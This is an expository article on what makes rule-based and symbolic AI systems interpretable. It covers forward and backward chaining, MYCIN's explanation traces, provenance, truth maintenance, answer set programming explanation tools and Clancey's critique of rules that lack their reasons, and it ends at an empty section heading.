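# What makes symbolic and rule-based systems interpretable, and how their outputs change with inputs

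## What is a rule-based system, and what does it mean to interpret one?

A rule-based system is a computer program that reaches conclusions by applying explicit rules to known facts. Each rule specifies a conclusion to draw or an action to take if certain conditions hold. Such programs belong to symbolic artificial intelligence because they operate on symbols with a stated meaning, such as "resident" or "savings above 10,000". In the 1970s and 1980s, they spread through medicine and industry as expert systems, which held a specialist's knowledge as rules. The usual example is MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections. Many companies and public bodies still use such rules to handle orders, taxes or benefits.

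Writers on AI commonly call rule-based systems interpretable, loosely meaning that a person can understand how they arrive at an output. But the term covers at least four properties, and a system may have only some of them. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how these systems work, which is easiest to see in a small example.

### The housing-grant example

Suppose a city gives a housing grant under five rules:

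- Income rule: an applicant has a low income if the income is below 20,000.
- Family rule: an applicant is needy if he or she has a low income and a dependant.
- Pension rule: an applicant is needy if he or she is a pensioner.
- Savings rule: an applicant is excluded if his or her savings exceed 10,000.
- Grant rule: an applicant gets the grant if he or she is a resident and needy, unless excluded.

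Five yes/no inputs settle every case: whether the applicant is a resident (R), has savings above 10,000 (S), has a low income (L), has a dependant (D) and is a pensioner (P). "Needy" and "excluded" are intermediate conclusions, which the program works out on the way. Substituting their definitions into the grant rule gives a single formula:

grant = R and not S and ((L and D) or P)

Five yes/no inputs allow 32 combinations, and the formula awards the grant in five of them. The three applicants used as examples below are all residents, and none has large savings.

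| Applicant | Income | Dependant | Pensioner | Needy under | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 19,500 | yes | yes | family rule and pension rule | yes |
| Ben | 19,900 | yes | no | family rule | yes |
| Carl | low | no | yes | pension rule | yes |

Real rule sets of this type are larger. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for turning statutes into code and includes a program for French family benefits. The program implements 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders. It has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law, and contains 83 definitions and rules. A comparison with OpenFisca, an older program for the same benefits, revealed a discrepancy concerning a single exception, under which the income cap does not apply to families with one child in the overseas territories.

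### Facts, rules and the inference engine

*The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a 1977 overview by Davis and King, divides a rule-based program into a set of rules, a data base of facts and an interpreter. The interpreter, now usually called the inference engine, is a general program that applies the rules to the facts and has no built-in knowledge of subjects such as housing or medicine. Rules don't call one another directly. They interact only through what they add to the data base, which is available to every other rule, so a programmer can often add or remove one rule without rewriting the rest.

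An engine can work in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the facts, finds the rules whose conditions hold, adds their conclusions to the database, and repeats until nothing new appears. For example, Ben's income of 19,900 satisfies the income rule, so the engine adds "low income". That new fact, together with his dependant, satisfies the family rule, so the engine adds "needy".

The grant rule needs more care because it applies "unless excluded". Logicians call this kind of condition default negation, which holds whenever the engine cannot derive the thing it names. The engine therefore has to finish applying the savings rule before it applies the grant rule. Ben's savings are small, so no rule excludes him and he gets the grant. An applicant whose savings nobody had entered would also get it, because the engine cannot derive "excluded" from a missing figure either.

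Backward chaining starts with a question, such as whether Carl gets the grant. The engine finds a rule that could yield a grant and treats each of its conditions as a new question. The database records whether Carl is a resident. Two rules could establish that he is needy. The family rule fails because he has no dependant, but the pension rule succeeds. The only rule that could exclude him fails, so the "unless" condition holds. When a fact is missing, this type of engine can prompt the user for it, and it requests only facts that bear on the goal.

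Davis and King considered backward chaining the easiest method to follow because it resembles part of human reasoning. They based this on their experience building systems and report no test with users. The method also affects which facts the engine checks. If the engine tries the family rule first and stops at the first success, it concludes that Ana is needy from her income and her dependant, and never checks her pension.

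### Rules that trigger actions and rules that state what follows

The housing-grant rules state what follows from what. A program made of such statements is a logic program, and Prolog and Datalog are the best-known languages for writing one. Many expert systems are production systems instead, in which a rule triggers an action that changes the database. The engine matches all rules against the current facts, picks one that applies, carries out its action and starts again. When several rules apply at once, the engine chooses among them using a policy known as conflict resolution. Davis and King list several such policies, including taking the first rule in a fixed order, the most specific rule, or the rule that mentions the most recently changed fact.

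This choice can decide the output. Suppose the city rewrites part of its scheme as actions. One rule sends an approval letter to any needy resident with no exclusion on file, and another puts an exclusion on file for anyone with savings above 10,000. For a needy resident pensioner with savings of 12,000 and no exclusion on file yet, both rules apply at once. The approval letter goes out if the engine picks the letter rule first, but not if it picks the exclusion rule first. In the logic program, the same pensioner has no claim to a grant, whatever order the rules are written in.

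The two families look alike because both use "if" and "then". Kowalski and Sadri (2016), in *Programming in Logic Without Logic Programming*, observe that hardly any of the systems with action-triggering rules give those rules a logical interpretation. One of their examples is the rule that if you see a wolf while you are outdoors, you cry wolf at the next moment. Read as a statement about the world, the rule can be made true by crying wolf when the wolf appears, or by going indoors beforehand so that the condition never arises. An ordinary production system only does the first, because it waits for the condition and then reacts. A person who reads its rules as plain statements will therefore expect a wider range of behaviour than the system can produce.

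A short list of production rules can still behave in ways that are hard to foresee. Davis and King called the step-by-step behaviour of production systems "often rather opaque", even on simple tasks. They discuss one by Donald Waterman that adds two single-digit numbers. It has five rules, and a conventional program for the same sum has five lines. After adding 4 and 2, the system has written seven new rules for itself, and it would not add at all if the last of the original five were moved to the front. The comparison is a little unfair, as Davis and King point out, because the rule version also stores its results for later use. But their explanation for the opacity applies even without that feature. A reader has to keep the whole data base in mind and scan every rule at every step, whereas a conventional program shows explicitly what comes next.

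### Models that learn their rules

People wrote the rules in all these examples. Machine learning can produce similar systems by using an algorithm to find the rules in past cases with known answers.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. The housing-grant scheme can be written as a tree with five tests, in the order residence, savings, pension, income and dependants, which stops as soon as the answer is certain. The tree has six end points, or leaves. Every applicant follows exactly one path from the top to a leaf, and each path amounts to a rule, such as "a resident pensioner without large savings gets the grant". Ana follows this path. The tree gives her the grant because of her pension and never tests her income, while the backward-chaining engine described above gave it to her because of her income and her dependant. The two programs give the same answer for all 32 combinations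 of inputs.

An ordered rule list is a chain of "if … else if …" rules in which the first rule whose condition is met determines the output. For the grant, it could read: if not a resident, refuse; else if savings exceed 10,000, refuse; else if a pensioner, grant; else if low income and a dependant, grant; else refuse. The pensioner rule is correct only in its place in the list, because on its own it would also give the grant to pensioners in other cities. Davis and King call this dependence on earlier rules implicit context, and warn that it often doesn't appear in the rule itself, although it may be critical to the system's performance.

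In an unordered rule set, each rule applies independently of the others, and several can apply to one case. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, note that such models therefore need a voting scheme, such as a majority vote among the rules that apply. They regard trees as inherently more interpretable because a tree needs no vote. Both rules that cover Ana favour the grant, so the overlap does no harm in her case. When the rules disagree, the reader has to know the voting scheme as well as the rules.

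A neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, contains no rules in this sense. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, passes the sum through a fixed mathematical function and sends the result to the next layer. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit the examples. A network could return the right answer for all 32 combinations of the five housing inputs without any single weight corresponding to "needy" or "excluded". Large networks have millions or even trillions of such parameters, according to *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano of work that joins rules and networks. The review contrasts models that are interpretable by design, including rule-based systems and decision trees, with opaque models that need a separate method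 to explain them afterwards.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

That contrast depends on "interpretable" having a settled meaning, but many papers use the word without defining it, as Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He asked that anyone who calls a model interpretable first define the word, and he proposed several definitions of transparency, by which he meant some understanding of how the model works.

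The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and the model and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the output. The housing-grant rules easily meet this standard. But Lipton noticed that a model can be very large even when a single prediction takes little work. A decision tree with 20 yes/no tests on every path has more than a million leaves, too many for anyone to survey, yet anyone can check a single case in 20 steps. He concluded that rule-based systems, like linear models and decision trees, are not intrinsically interpretable, because a list of rules can be too long for anyone to follow. Experiments would have to determine how long that is. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) also says that people can't work through a model in their heads if it has a very large number of rules, even simple ones.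 The French family benefits, with their 83 definitions and rules, are probably already too complex for most people to work through this way.

A model can also be interpretable in its parts. Lipton calls this decomposability, and it means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, which a doctor would understand. The inputs themselves must be meaningful, which Guidotti and colleagues also require. This condition is easy to break by accident. In their worked example, a tree for diagnosing Covid-19 tests whether a patient's lung capacity is at most −1.02. The number is negative because they rescaled the measurements around their average, so a doctor would have to convert it back into litres to make sense of it.

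Familiar words can also mislead readers. In the housing-grant rules, "needy" means exactly what the family rule and the pension rule define it to mean. A pensioner with an income of 80,000 is needy under these rules, so a reader who relies on the everyday sense of the word will get the case wrong.

The housing-grant formula suggests that a model can be simple enough to simulate without having intelligible parts. If its five inputs were labelled x1 to x5, a person could still compute every output by hand without knowing what any input stands for. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, instead treats these notions as nested, so that a model simple enough to simulate also has intelligible parts.

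Interpreting a system can also mean tracing a given output back to the steps that produced it. Lipton has no separate term for this. His third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, but he wrote that no such guarantee existed for deep neural networks. Later papers used the term differently. In *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, it means understanding the procedure by which a model generates its output, and in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), it means that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. These definitions are close to tracing but too broad. A neural network with published weights is also open to scrutiny in this sense, since anyone can list all its multiplications for a given input. A rule-based system differs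 in that each step applies a rule with named conditions to named facts.

Finally, a person may be able to predict how the output changes with the inputs. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested this with a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and also how the formula behaves when one of its variables moves within an interval. The paper uses answers to the interval questions as a measure of decomposability, though it acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure it. It is better to keep prediction separate from decomposability, because someone can understand every part of a rule set, and every step of one decision, and still mispredict the next decision.

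For example, Ana and Ben both have a low income and a dependant, so a backward-chaining engine that tries the family rule first and stops there produces the same list of successful steps for both. If both incomes rise by 1,000, to 20,500 for Ana and 20,900 for Ben, Ben loses the grant but Ana keeps it because of a pension that isn't in the list of steps behind her original decision.

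## How does a rule-based system show how it reached a conclusion?

The lists of steps behind Ana's and Ben's grants are simple traces. A trace records which rules an engine tried in one run, which succeeded and which facts they used. A program that keeps a trace can search it when a user questions a conclusion. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, is a well-documented early example. It chains backward from goals such as identifying a bacterium.

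MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective from the MYCIN project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule in Lisp, the system's programming language. The group realized that showing the rule in English would partly explain to a doctor why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis then expanded this into two commands, WHY and HOW, and built the record that both search. When the project later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a program that gives clinical advice.

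### The history tree

The record is a tree of goals. Each node holds one thing the program tried to find out, the question it put to the doctor (if any) and the rules it tried, each marked as a success or with the clause that failed. If a rule needs a value that the program doesn't have yet, finding that value becomes a new goal one level down. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of such a tree. In plain words it looks like this:

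- Identity of the organism: question 7; Rule 009 failed at clause 1, Rule 003 succeeded
  - Gram stain: question 11, no rules
  - Category of the organism: Rule 037 succeeded
    - Whether the infection began in hospital: question 15, no rules

The gram stain is a dye test that classifies bacteria as positive or negative. Rule 009 requires a negative stain (clause 1) and a round shape (clause 2). In the dialogue that accompanies the tree, the organism has a negative stain but is rod-shaped, so the rule should have failed at clause 2. The tree lists clause 1 as the failure, which is probably a mistake. A reader can catch it only because the tree shows which clause failed.

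MYCIN prints a rule in English by filling in templates. Its rules use 60 standard building blocks, each with its own template, so a new rule made of existing blocks needs no separate description.

### WHY and HOW

The published dialogue begins at question 15, when MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN moves up its tree of goals to the next one, the category of the organism, and prints Rule 037, which connects the two goals. The printout lists what the program has already established: the gram stain is negative, and the organism is rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). It then shows what the program still needs to establish, which is whether the infection began in hospital. If it did not, there is strong evidence (0.8 on a scale where 1 is certainty) that the organism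 belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli.

Typing WHY again moves up another level. MYCIN prints Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism. The blood culture came from a sterile source, so under this rule, if the organism also matches some member of the category in its oxygen needs and growth pattern, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is that member.

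The HOW command traces a conclusion back down the reasoning tree. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it prints that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 for this and 0.2 for an organism that lives without oxygen. For the negative gram stain, MYCIN prints only "You said so" and the number of the question. That branch ends in something the doctor typed, so a doctor who mistyped it can see the mistake.

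The WHY command can give a reason for a question because a backward-chaining engine normally asks only when a rule needs the answer. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that doctors disliked the order of MYCIN's questions, so its builders changed it to ask a fixed group of them as soon as a new culture or organism came up, even if no rule needed the answers yet. MYCIN asks these questions at that point because of medical custom, which no rule in the tree states.

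A rule's wording can also change while its number stays the same. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe prints a 1975 wording of Rule 037 that requires an aerobic organism and doesn't mention hospitals. Someone who later reads a saved trace that records only "Rule 037 succeeded" could therefore look up the wrong conditions. A trace kept for later use needs to include the text of the rules as they were when the system ran.

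### Why the program did not reach a conclusion

In another published exchange, the doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. No step in the run produced streptococcus, so the program has to start from the rules. MYCIN stores a list of the rules that can set each value it can infer. It reads the conclusions of those rules and finds that only Rule 033 names streptococcus. The history tree shows that MYCIN never tried this rule because its second clause requires a round organism, and MYCIN had already established that the organism wasn't round. When the doctor asks why it isn't round, MYCIN prints that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

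MYCIN can also skip a rule for reasons that have little to do with the patient. In one run, it skipped Rule 112 because using it would have made the reasoning circular. To identify the organism, MYCIN tried Rule 021, which required an earlier organism with possibly the same identity. To find one, it tried Rule 005, which required the current organism's oxygen needs. To determine those, it tried Rule 031, which required the current organism's category. Rule 112 would have derived that category from the organism's identity, which MYCIN was still trying to determine.

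A system can use the same record to answer questions about a single fact. When a doctor asks how MYCIN used the organism's oxygen needs, it lists three rules that used the fact, five that failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but did not succeed.

These answers come from short routines, each for one type of question. The programmers wrote their knowledge of how the engine works into the routines, which never read the engine's own code. If someone changed the engine without updating the routines, the explanations would describe the old engine. The project's retrospective lists further weaknesses. Some simple questions could mean four or five things depending on what the user already knew, and MYCIN did not keep track of the earlier conversation. It also lacked the reasons behind its rules.

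A report of why a rule failed can also leave out some of the reasons. As Shortliffe explains, the engine checks a rule's conditions one at a time and stops at the first false one. Suppose the housing office used such an engine, and a pensioner from outside the city applied with savings of 15,000. The trace would show only that the grant rule failed on residence. If the pensioner moved to the city and applied again, the rule would fail on savings.

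### One derivation or all of them

Success raises a similar problem because a conclusion can have more than one derivation. A derivation is a proof tree with the conclusion at the root, a rule at each branch point and input facts at the leaves. Ana's grant has two derivations because she counts as needy under both the family rule and the pension rule.

An engine that stops after the family rule prints only the derivation from Ana's income and dependant. Every line is true, but she could easily conclude that a pay rise would make her lose the grant.

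MYCIN often did better because its engine considered all the rules on a hypothesis instead of stopping at the first success. Its builders designed it this way because most of its rules gave less than certain conclusions. When a doctor asks how it concluded that an organism is E. coli, it lists three rules and an earlier answer from the doctor. But MYCIN stopped trying rules once a conclusion was certain. In one run, it never tried Rule 178, which could have shown that a culture came from a sterile source, because it had already established that with certainty. The housing-grant rules all give certain conclusions, so an engine like MYCIN's would probably also stop after the family rule.

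Database researchers have a general method for recording every derivation. They use the word provenance for a record of where an answer came from. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, give each input fact a tag and calculate a tag for each conclusion from these. They multiply the tags of facts that a derivation uses together, and add up the results for alternative derivations. If the savings condition is left aside, Ana's grant has the tag

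R × (L × D + P) = R × L × D + R × P

Each term on the right is one derivation. An older method, why-provenance, collects all the contributing facts in one set. For Ana the set is {R, L, D, P}, which does not show that her pension would be enough without her low income and dependant.

Green and colleagues show the same loss in a query that combines rows of a three-row table. Two of its answers have the same why-provenance, rows r and s, but their polynomials are 2s² + rs and 2r² + rs. Each answer has three derivations. Two use a single row twice, and the third uses both rows. If row r turns out to be wrong, the first answer can still be derived from row s alone, but the second has no derivation left.

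The main theorem of the paper makes such polynomials reusable. A program can calculate the polynomial once and then substitute values of many different kinds, provided that their versions of addition and multiplication obey the usual laws. Mathematicians call such a system a commutative semiring, and it doesn't need subtraction. For Ana, three substitutions give three different pieces of information:

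| Values for the facts | "+" means | "×" means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each fact | add | multiply | 2, the number of derivations |
| L false, the rest true | or | and | true: she keeps the grant after a pay rise |
| Documents needed as proof: R 1, L 3, D 1, P 1 | take the smaller | add | 2, for residence and pension |

Rules that refer back to themselves can give one answer infinitely many derivations. Suppose the city also counts anyone who lives with a needy person as needy, and Ana and Carl share a flat. Ana's need then follows from her pension, but also from Carl's need, which follows from Ana's, and each pass around this loop adds another derivation. For such cases, Green and colleagues replace polynomials with sums that can be infinite, and they give an algorithm that determines whether the sum for an answer is finite.

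The method covers only rules without negation, so the savings condition has to stay outside the formula. One workaround is to finish evaluating the savings rule first and add a factor N, which is 1 if the engine has found no exclusion and 0 if it has. The tag becomes R × N × (L × D + P), which records that the grant depended on the absence of an exclusion, but not why there was none.

### Withdrawing a conclusion when its reasons fail

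If a fact changes after a program has used it, stored reasons show which conclusions to withdraw. Jon Doyle worked on this problem at MIT in the late 1970s and called his programs truth maintenance systems. Such a system records the reasons for each statement a program accepts and revises the accepted statements when something changes.

For Ben, the system would store that "low income" depends on his income figure, that "needy" depends on "low income" and his dependant, and that the grant depends on "needy", his residence and the absence of an exclusion. If his income rises to 20,900, "low income" loses its only support, so the system withdraws it, then "needy", then the grant. Ana remains "needy" because her pension also supports that conclusion. But if the engine had stopped after the family rule and stored nothing about her pension, the system would withdraw her grant too, and the engine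 would have to search again to restore it.

Recording what each result depended on also saves computation. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) presents a deliberately awkward puzzle with three yes/no choices and some lengthy calculations. Trying every combination takes 24 of these calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which undoes the latest choice after a contradiction, takes 14. Eight of those 14 are still unnecessary, and recording dependencies would avoid most of the eight.

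Doyle's type of system keeps one consistent set of statements at a time, while de Kleer's labels every statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Suppose Ben's payslip shows 19,900 but his tax record shows 20,300. De Kleer's type of system can keep both figures and label "low income" with the assumption that the payslip is right. It also lists the two figures together as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that contradict each other. A clerk can then see what follows from each document without starting again.

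The label for "Ana is needy" would contain two sets, {L, D} and {P}. The system deletes any set that contains another, so only minimal sets remain. These resemble sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of input values that determine the output regardless of the other inputs.

Keeping every minimal set can take a lot of time and memory. If a conclusion needs ten conditions and each can be met in two independent ways, its label holds 1,024 sets. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) compares de Kleer's method with a simpler one that stores one reason for each new statement. The simpler method answers a query in time proportional to the size of the rule set, whereas de Kleer's can take exponential time and memory. In some applications the labels stay small, and de Kleer's method is then faster because it has worked out the answers in advance. There may therefore be a good reason for an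 engine to keep only one of Ana's derivations, but the user needs to know that it does.

### Explaining why something is absent

Default negation makes tracing harder. A program can display the derivation of Ana's need. But "not excluded" holds because no derivation of "excluded" exists, so the program has to show that every way of deriving "excluded" fails.

MYCIN's builders partly addressed this by writing defaults as explicit rules. If no rule established a value, the program treated the value as unknown. A default rule has the form "if the value of X is still unknown after an attempt to find it, conclude Z", and it appears in the trace like any other rule. By contrast, when the housing-grant program passes an applicant whose savings figure is missing, a trace of successful rules contains no line about the missing figure.

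Several newer tools address the problem in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which one set of rules can have several solutions, or answer sets. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026) review these tools in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, using a 25-year-old donkey as an example. The owner sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and a donkey is a musician unless its owner sells it.

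To test a proposed solution, such as the one in which the owner sells the donkey, one first removes every rule whose "unless" part the proposal contradicts. This removes the musician rule, because the proposal includes the sale. One then applies the remaining rules without their "unless" parts. The result is an old donkey and a sale, exactly as proposed, so the proposal is an answer set. The opposite proposal, in which the donkey is a musician and stays with its owner, passes the same test.

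xclingo explains the sale by two facts: the animal is a donkey, and it is old. xASP2 adds a third reason, marked as an assumption, that the donkey is not a musician. This explanation is more complete because the sale depends on that assumption. But the assumption can't be explained further without circularity, since the donkey is not a musician only because its owner sells it. The rules give no reason to prefer this solution to the other, in which the donkey is a musician and is not sold.

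xclingo is the more convenient tool for readers who don't program. Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020), in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, designed it so that a programmer can attach a sentence to each rule as a comment, which ordinary solvers ignore. The tool assembles the sentences into a derivation tree. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023) supplies the theory behind version 2.0 and proves that every answer set has at least one explanation of this kind. However, as Eiter and colleagues point out, xclingo can only explain statements that are in the answer set. It could explain Ana's grant but not why another applicant has none, unless the programmer had written "refused" as a conclusion with its own rules.

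xASP2 explains both true and false statements. According to *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (2023), it also tries to keep the number of assumptions as small as possible. The housing-grant rules would need none, because they contain no loop like the donkey's and the facts settle whether an applicant is excluded. But xASP2 treats a statement that is already settled as false as an end point. Ana's tree would therefore stop at "excluded: false" and might never reach her savings.

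Another tool, s(CASP), does follow the absence down to the facts. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, describe how it works. Before the program runs, a compiler writes extra rules for the opposite of each conclusion. It assumes that the existing rules are complete, so an applicant is needy only if the family rule or the pension rule applies. It follows that an applicant is not needy if both rules fail. The compiler treats each rule in the same way, so the family rule fails if the applicant lacks a low income or a dependant. The engine can then prove a negative statement by ordinary backward chaining. After Ben's pay rise, the proof would look roughly like this:

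- No grant: Ben is a resident, but he is not needy
  - The family rule fails: his income of 20,900 is not below 20,000
  - The pension rule fails: he is not a pensioner

Ben's residence is no reason to refuse him. It appears in the proof because s(CASP) adds such conditions to avoid repeating searches. The same happens in Arias and colleagues' main example, a program for choosing eye treatments. The program recommends lens implants for a patient called Peter and rejects laser surgery because he is a student without rich parents and so short of money. The proof that he should not have laser surgery also lists his short sight, even though that is one of the conditions for the surgery.

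The proof also omits a reason. Laser surgery is unsuitable if the patient is to have a corrective lens, as Peter is, but s(CASP) generates only one of the two reasons against surgery. Arias and colleagues regard this as a strength, because justifying everything can multiply the number of explanations exponentially. They suggest adding an option for users who want all the derivations. As with Ana, a user who sees a single reason may wrongly think that removing it would change the result.

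The shorter proofs save time. In another example, Bob spends each evening at the opera or at home, and always stays home on Mondays. An ordinary solver lists 64 answer sets, one for each way of filling the other six evenings. s(CASP) gives a single answer, that Bob can be at the opera on any day except Monday. xclingo took ten times as long to explain the results because it had to process every answer set.

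People have begun to use these proofs in settings where someone has to approve a decision. Arias and colleagues tried s(CASP) on an advisory system for chronic heart failure, and *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) uses it to assess whether a drone is ready to fly. UCOREXPLAIN, a more recent tool described by Eiter and colleagues, instead assumes the opposite of the conclusion and looks for a set of rules that lead to a contradiction in simple steps. According to the review, there are still questions users are likely to ask that no existing tool answers well.

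### Steps that leave no rule to cite

All these methods need a rule behind each step, but real systems also contain ordinary code. MYCIN diagnosed infections with rules but at first chose drugs with a Lisp procedure, so its explanation facility could trace how it reached a diagnosis but not how it chose drugs. Clancey recalls in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* that repeated patches had made the procedure's logic too confusing to explain easily. Rules alone did not suit the task because the program had to compare combinations of drugs. The best drugs for four organisms may be four different ones, but a patient should usually get no more than two.

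Clancey rewrote the procedure as a series of distinct steps that leave records. The program first ranks the drugs for each organism as first, second or third choices. It then proposes combinations in a fixed order, starting with a single first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then one first-choice and one second-choice drug. It checks whether each combination covers all the likely organisms, avoids two drugs of the same class and is safe for the patient. The program prescribes the first combination that passes. For every drug, it stores the reasons for keeping or rejecting it.

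With these records, MYCIN could explain why it prescribed chloramphenicol for E. coli. The drug is a treatment of choice for E. coli in meningitis, the organism was sensitive to it, and the patient had no contraindications to it. It was also part of the smallest combination of drugs that covered all the organisms. MYCIN rejected penicillin for a staphylococcus because it was not certain that the organism was sensitive to it.

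MYCIN cannot always point to a specific reason for leaving out a drug combination. When a doctor asks why it did not give ampicillin with gentamicin, it prints a message that the pair was plausible and no step had rejected it, but the best therapy did not include it. The doctor can then enter a full prescription, which the program compares with its own. In the published case, MYCIN's prescription ranks higher because it combines a first-choice and a second-choice drug, while the doctor's combines a first-choice and a third-choice drug.

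## Why can a complete trace still fail to explain?

MYCIN's records could show a doctor which step had produced a prescription, but they were much less useful to students. In the late 1970s, Clancey built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to discuss patients with medical students. GUIDON could cite every rule behind a diagnosis. But as Clancey reported in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, it could not explain why a rule was right or why MYCIN asked its questions in a particular order.

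### A rule without its reasons

Clancey had run into this problem himself when he joined the MYCIN project in 1975. He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he wrote an essay that year on why one short rule was so hard to understand. The rule, as given in the 1983 study, is that a patient under 8 years old should not get tetracycline, an antibiotic. Clancey knew what the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

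MYCIN's rule against prescribing tetracycline to young children leaves out a chain of causes. Tetracycline binds in a child's growing bones, which discolours the teeth permanently. People don't want black teeth, so doctors avoid the drug. MYCIN can apply the rule without these steps because they are the same for every child.

Omitting the reason for a rule matters in unusual cases. Clancey points out that tetracycline won't kill a young patient, but the infection might. A doctor who knows that the rule against giving young patients tetracycline is meant to protect their teeth can decide to break it. MYCIN's trace would show only that the patient's age had ruled out the drug.

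Deciding how much of the missing reasoning to supply is hard. An account of tetracycline's effect on teeth could continue down to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thought most readers would be satisfied much earlier, once they could connect the rule to something familiar, such as a drug having an unwanted side effect. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, let users set the level of detail by rating their expertise from 1 to 10. At level 3, their program explains that an overactive parathyroid gland raises the calcium in the blood, which causes kidney stones. If the user wants more detail, it adds that the calcium comes from the breakdown of bone and passes into the urine. The system's builders had to rate the complexity and importance of every concept by hand, and write a short text wherever they chose not to break a step down further.

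Experts can't always supply the reasons either. The doctors Clancey questioned often couldn't justify rules that they believed and followed. Some of the reasons people learn are also wrong. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research had discredited this account, but it still helped them remember the rule. A sound rule can therefore have a false justification that still satisfies a reader.

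Some rules need little justification. The MYCIN rule that a male patient is not pregnant is common knowledge, and others follow from medical definitions or from the identifying properties of a type of bacteria. Clancey thought it was enough to tell a student this. The housing-grant rules are mostly definitions, since the city decides who counts as needy. A clerk can justify them by citing the regulation, but that doesn't explain why the city set the savings limit at 10,000.

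### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey's main example of a causal rule is Rule 543, which he calls the steroids rule. It applies if the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. It concludes that there is some evidence for E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella pneumoniae (0.2) or Pseudomonas aeruginosa.

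In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. A doctor who keeps typing WHY sees three rules in turn. If the patient is not a compromised host, he is not immunosuppressed. If he is not immunosuppressed, he has not received steroids. If he is receiving steroids, Rule 543 applies. These rules cover every step from the question to the diagnosis, but they don't explain what steroids have to do with E. coli.

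Clancey divided the missing knowledge into three kinds:

- Support is the reason why a rule is right. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.
- Structure is how the concepts in the rules are related. Steroid treatment is one of several things that can compromise a patient's defences, and the three organisms all belong to the gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis.
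- Strategy is the plan for what to consider next. A doctor checks early on whether the patient's defences are compromised, because if they are, the list of possible organisms gets longer.

MYCIN's rules contained no support. No rule even stated that E. coli is a bacterium. Some of the structure and strategy was there, but only in how the rule writers had arranged the rules.

### What the order of clauses and rules concealed

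Rule 535 links alcoholism to the bacterium Diplococcus pneumoniae. It has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Their order makes no logical difference, but MYCIN stops at the first false condition, so the age condition prevents it from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. The conditions about meningitis make the program determine the general type of disease before it considers particular organisms. Only the last condition is evidence for Diplococcus, but nothing in the rule distinguishes it from the other four.

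Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* identifies another hidden principle in the same rule. When laboratory evidence is available, this rule doesn't apply, but a companion rule still counts the patient's alcoholism and gives it less weight. Forty pairs of MYCIN's rules follow this principle, but it isn't stated anywhere.

The order of MYCIN's rules was arbitrary. The system tried all the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It therefore considered alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543). In one consultation, it asked in a row about neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, ear infections, removal of the spleen and burns. This sequence followed no medical plan, though a student could easily look for one.

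This affected GUIDON's teaching. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes a session about a 34-year-old patient. The student suggests the bacterium Neisseria meningitidis, citing the patient's age, and GUIDON replies that age is not evidence for it. One of MYCIN's rules does link Neisseria to ages 15 to 55, but some of that rule's other conditions were still unknown, so MYCIN had not yet drawn any conclusion. GUIDON also could not tell that age was evidence in this rule, whereas in the alcoholism rule it only prevents a silly question. It rejected a reasonable answer because the student had suggested the organism earlier than MYCIN would have.

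The order of conditions can have a similar effect in the housing-grant example. Suppose a programmer rewrites the family rule so that the dependant condition comes before the low-income condition. The rules still give the same answer for all 32 combinations of inputs, but a backward-chaining engine now asks about dependants before income. The trace doesn't show an applicant why the questions come in that order.

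### Separating the strategy from the medicine

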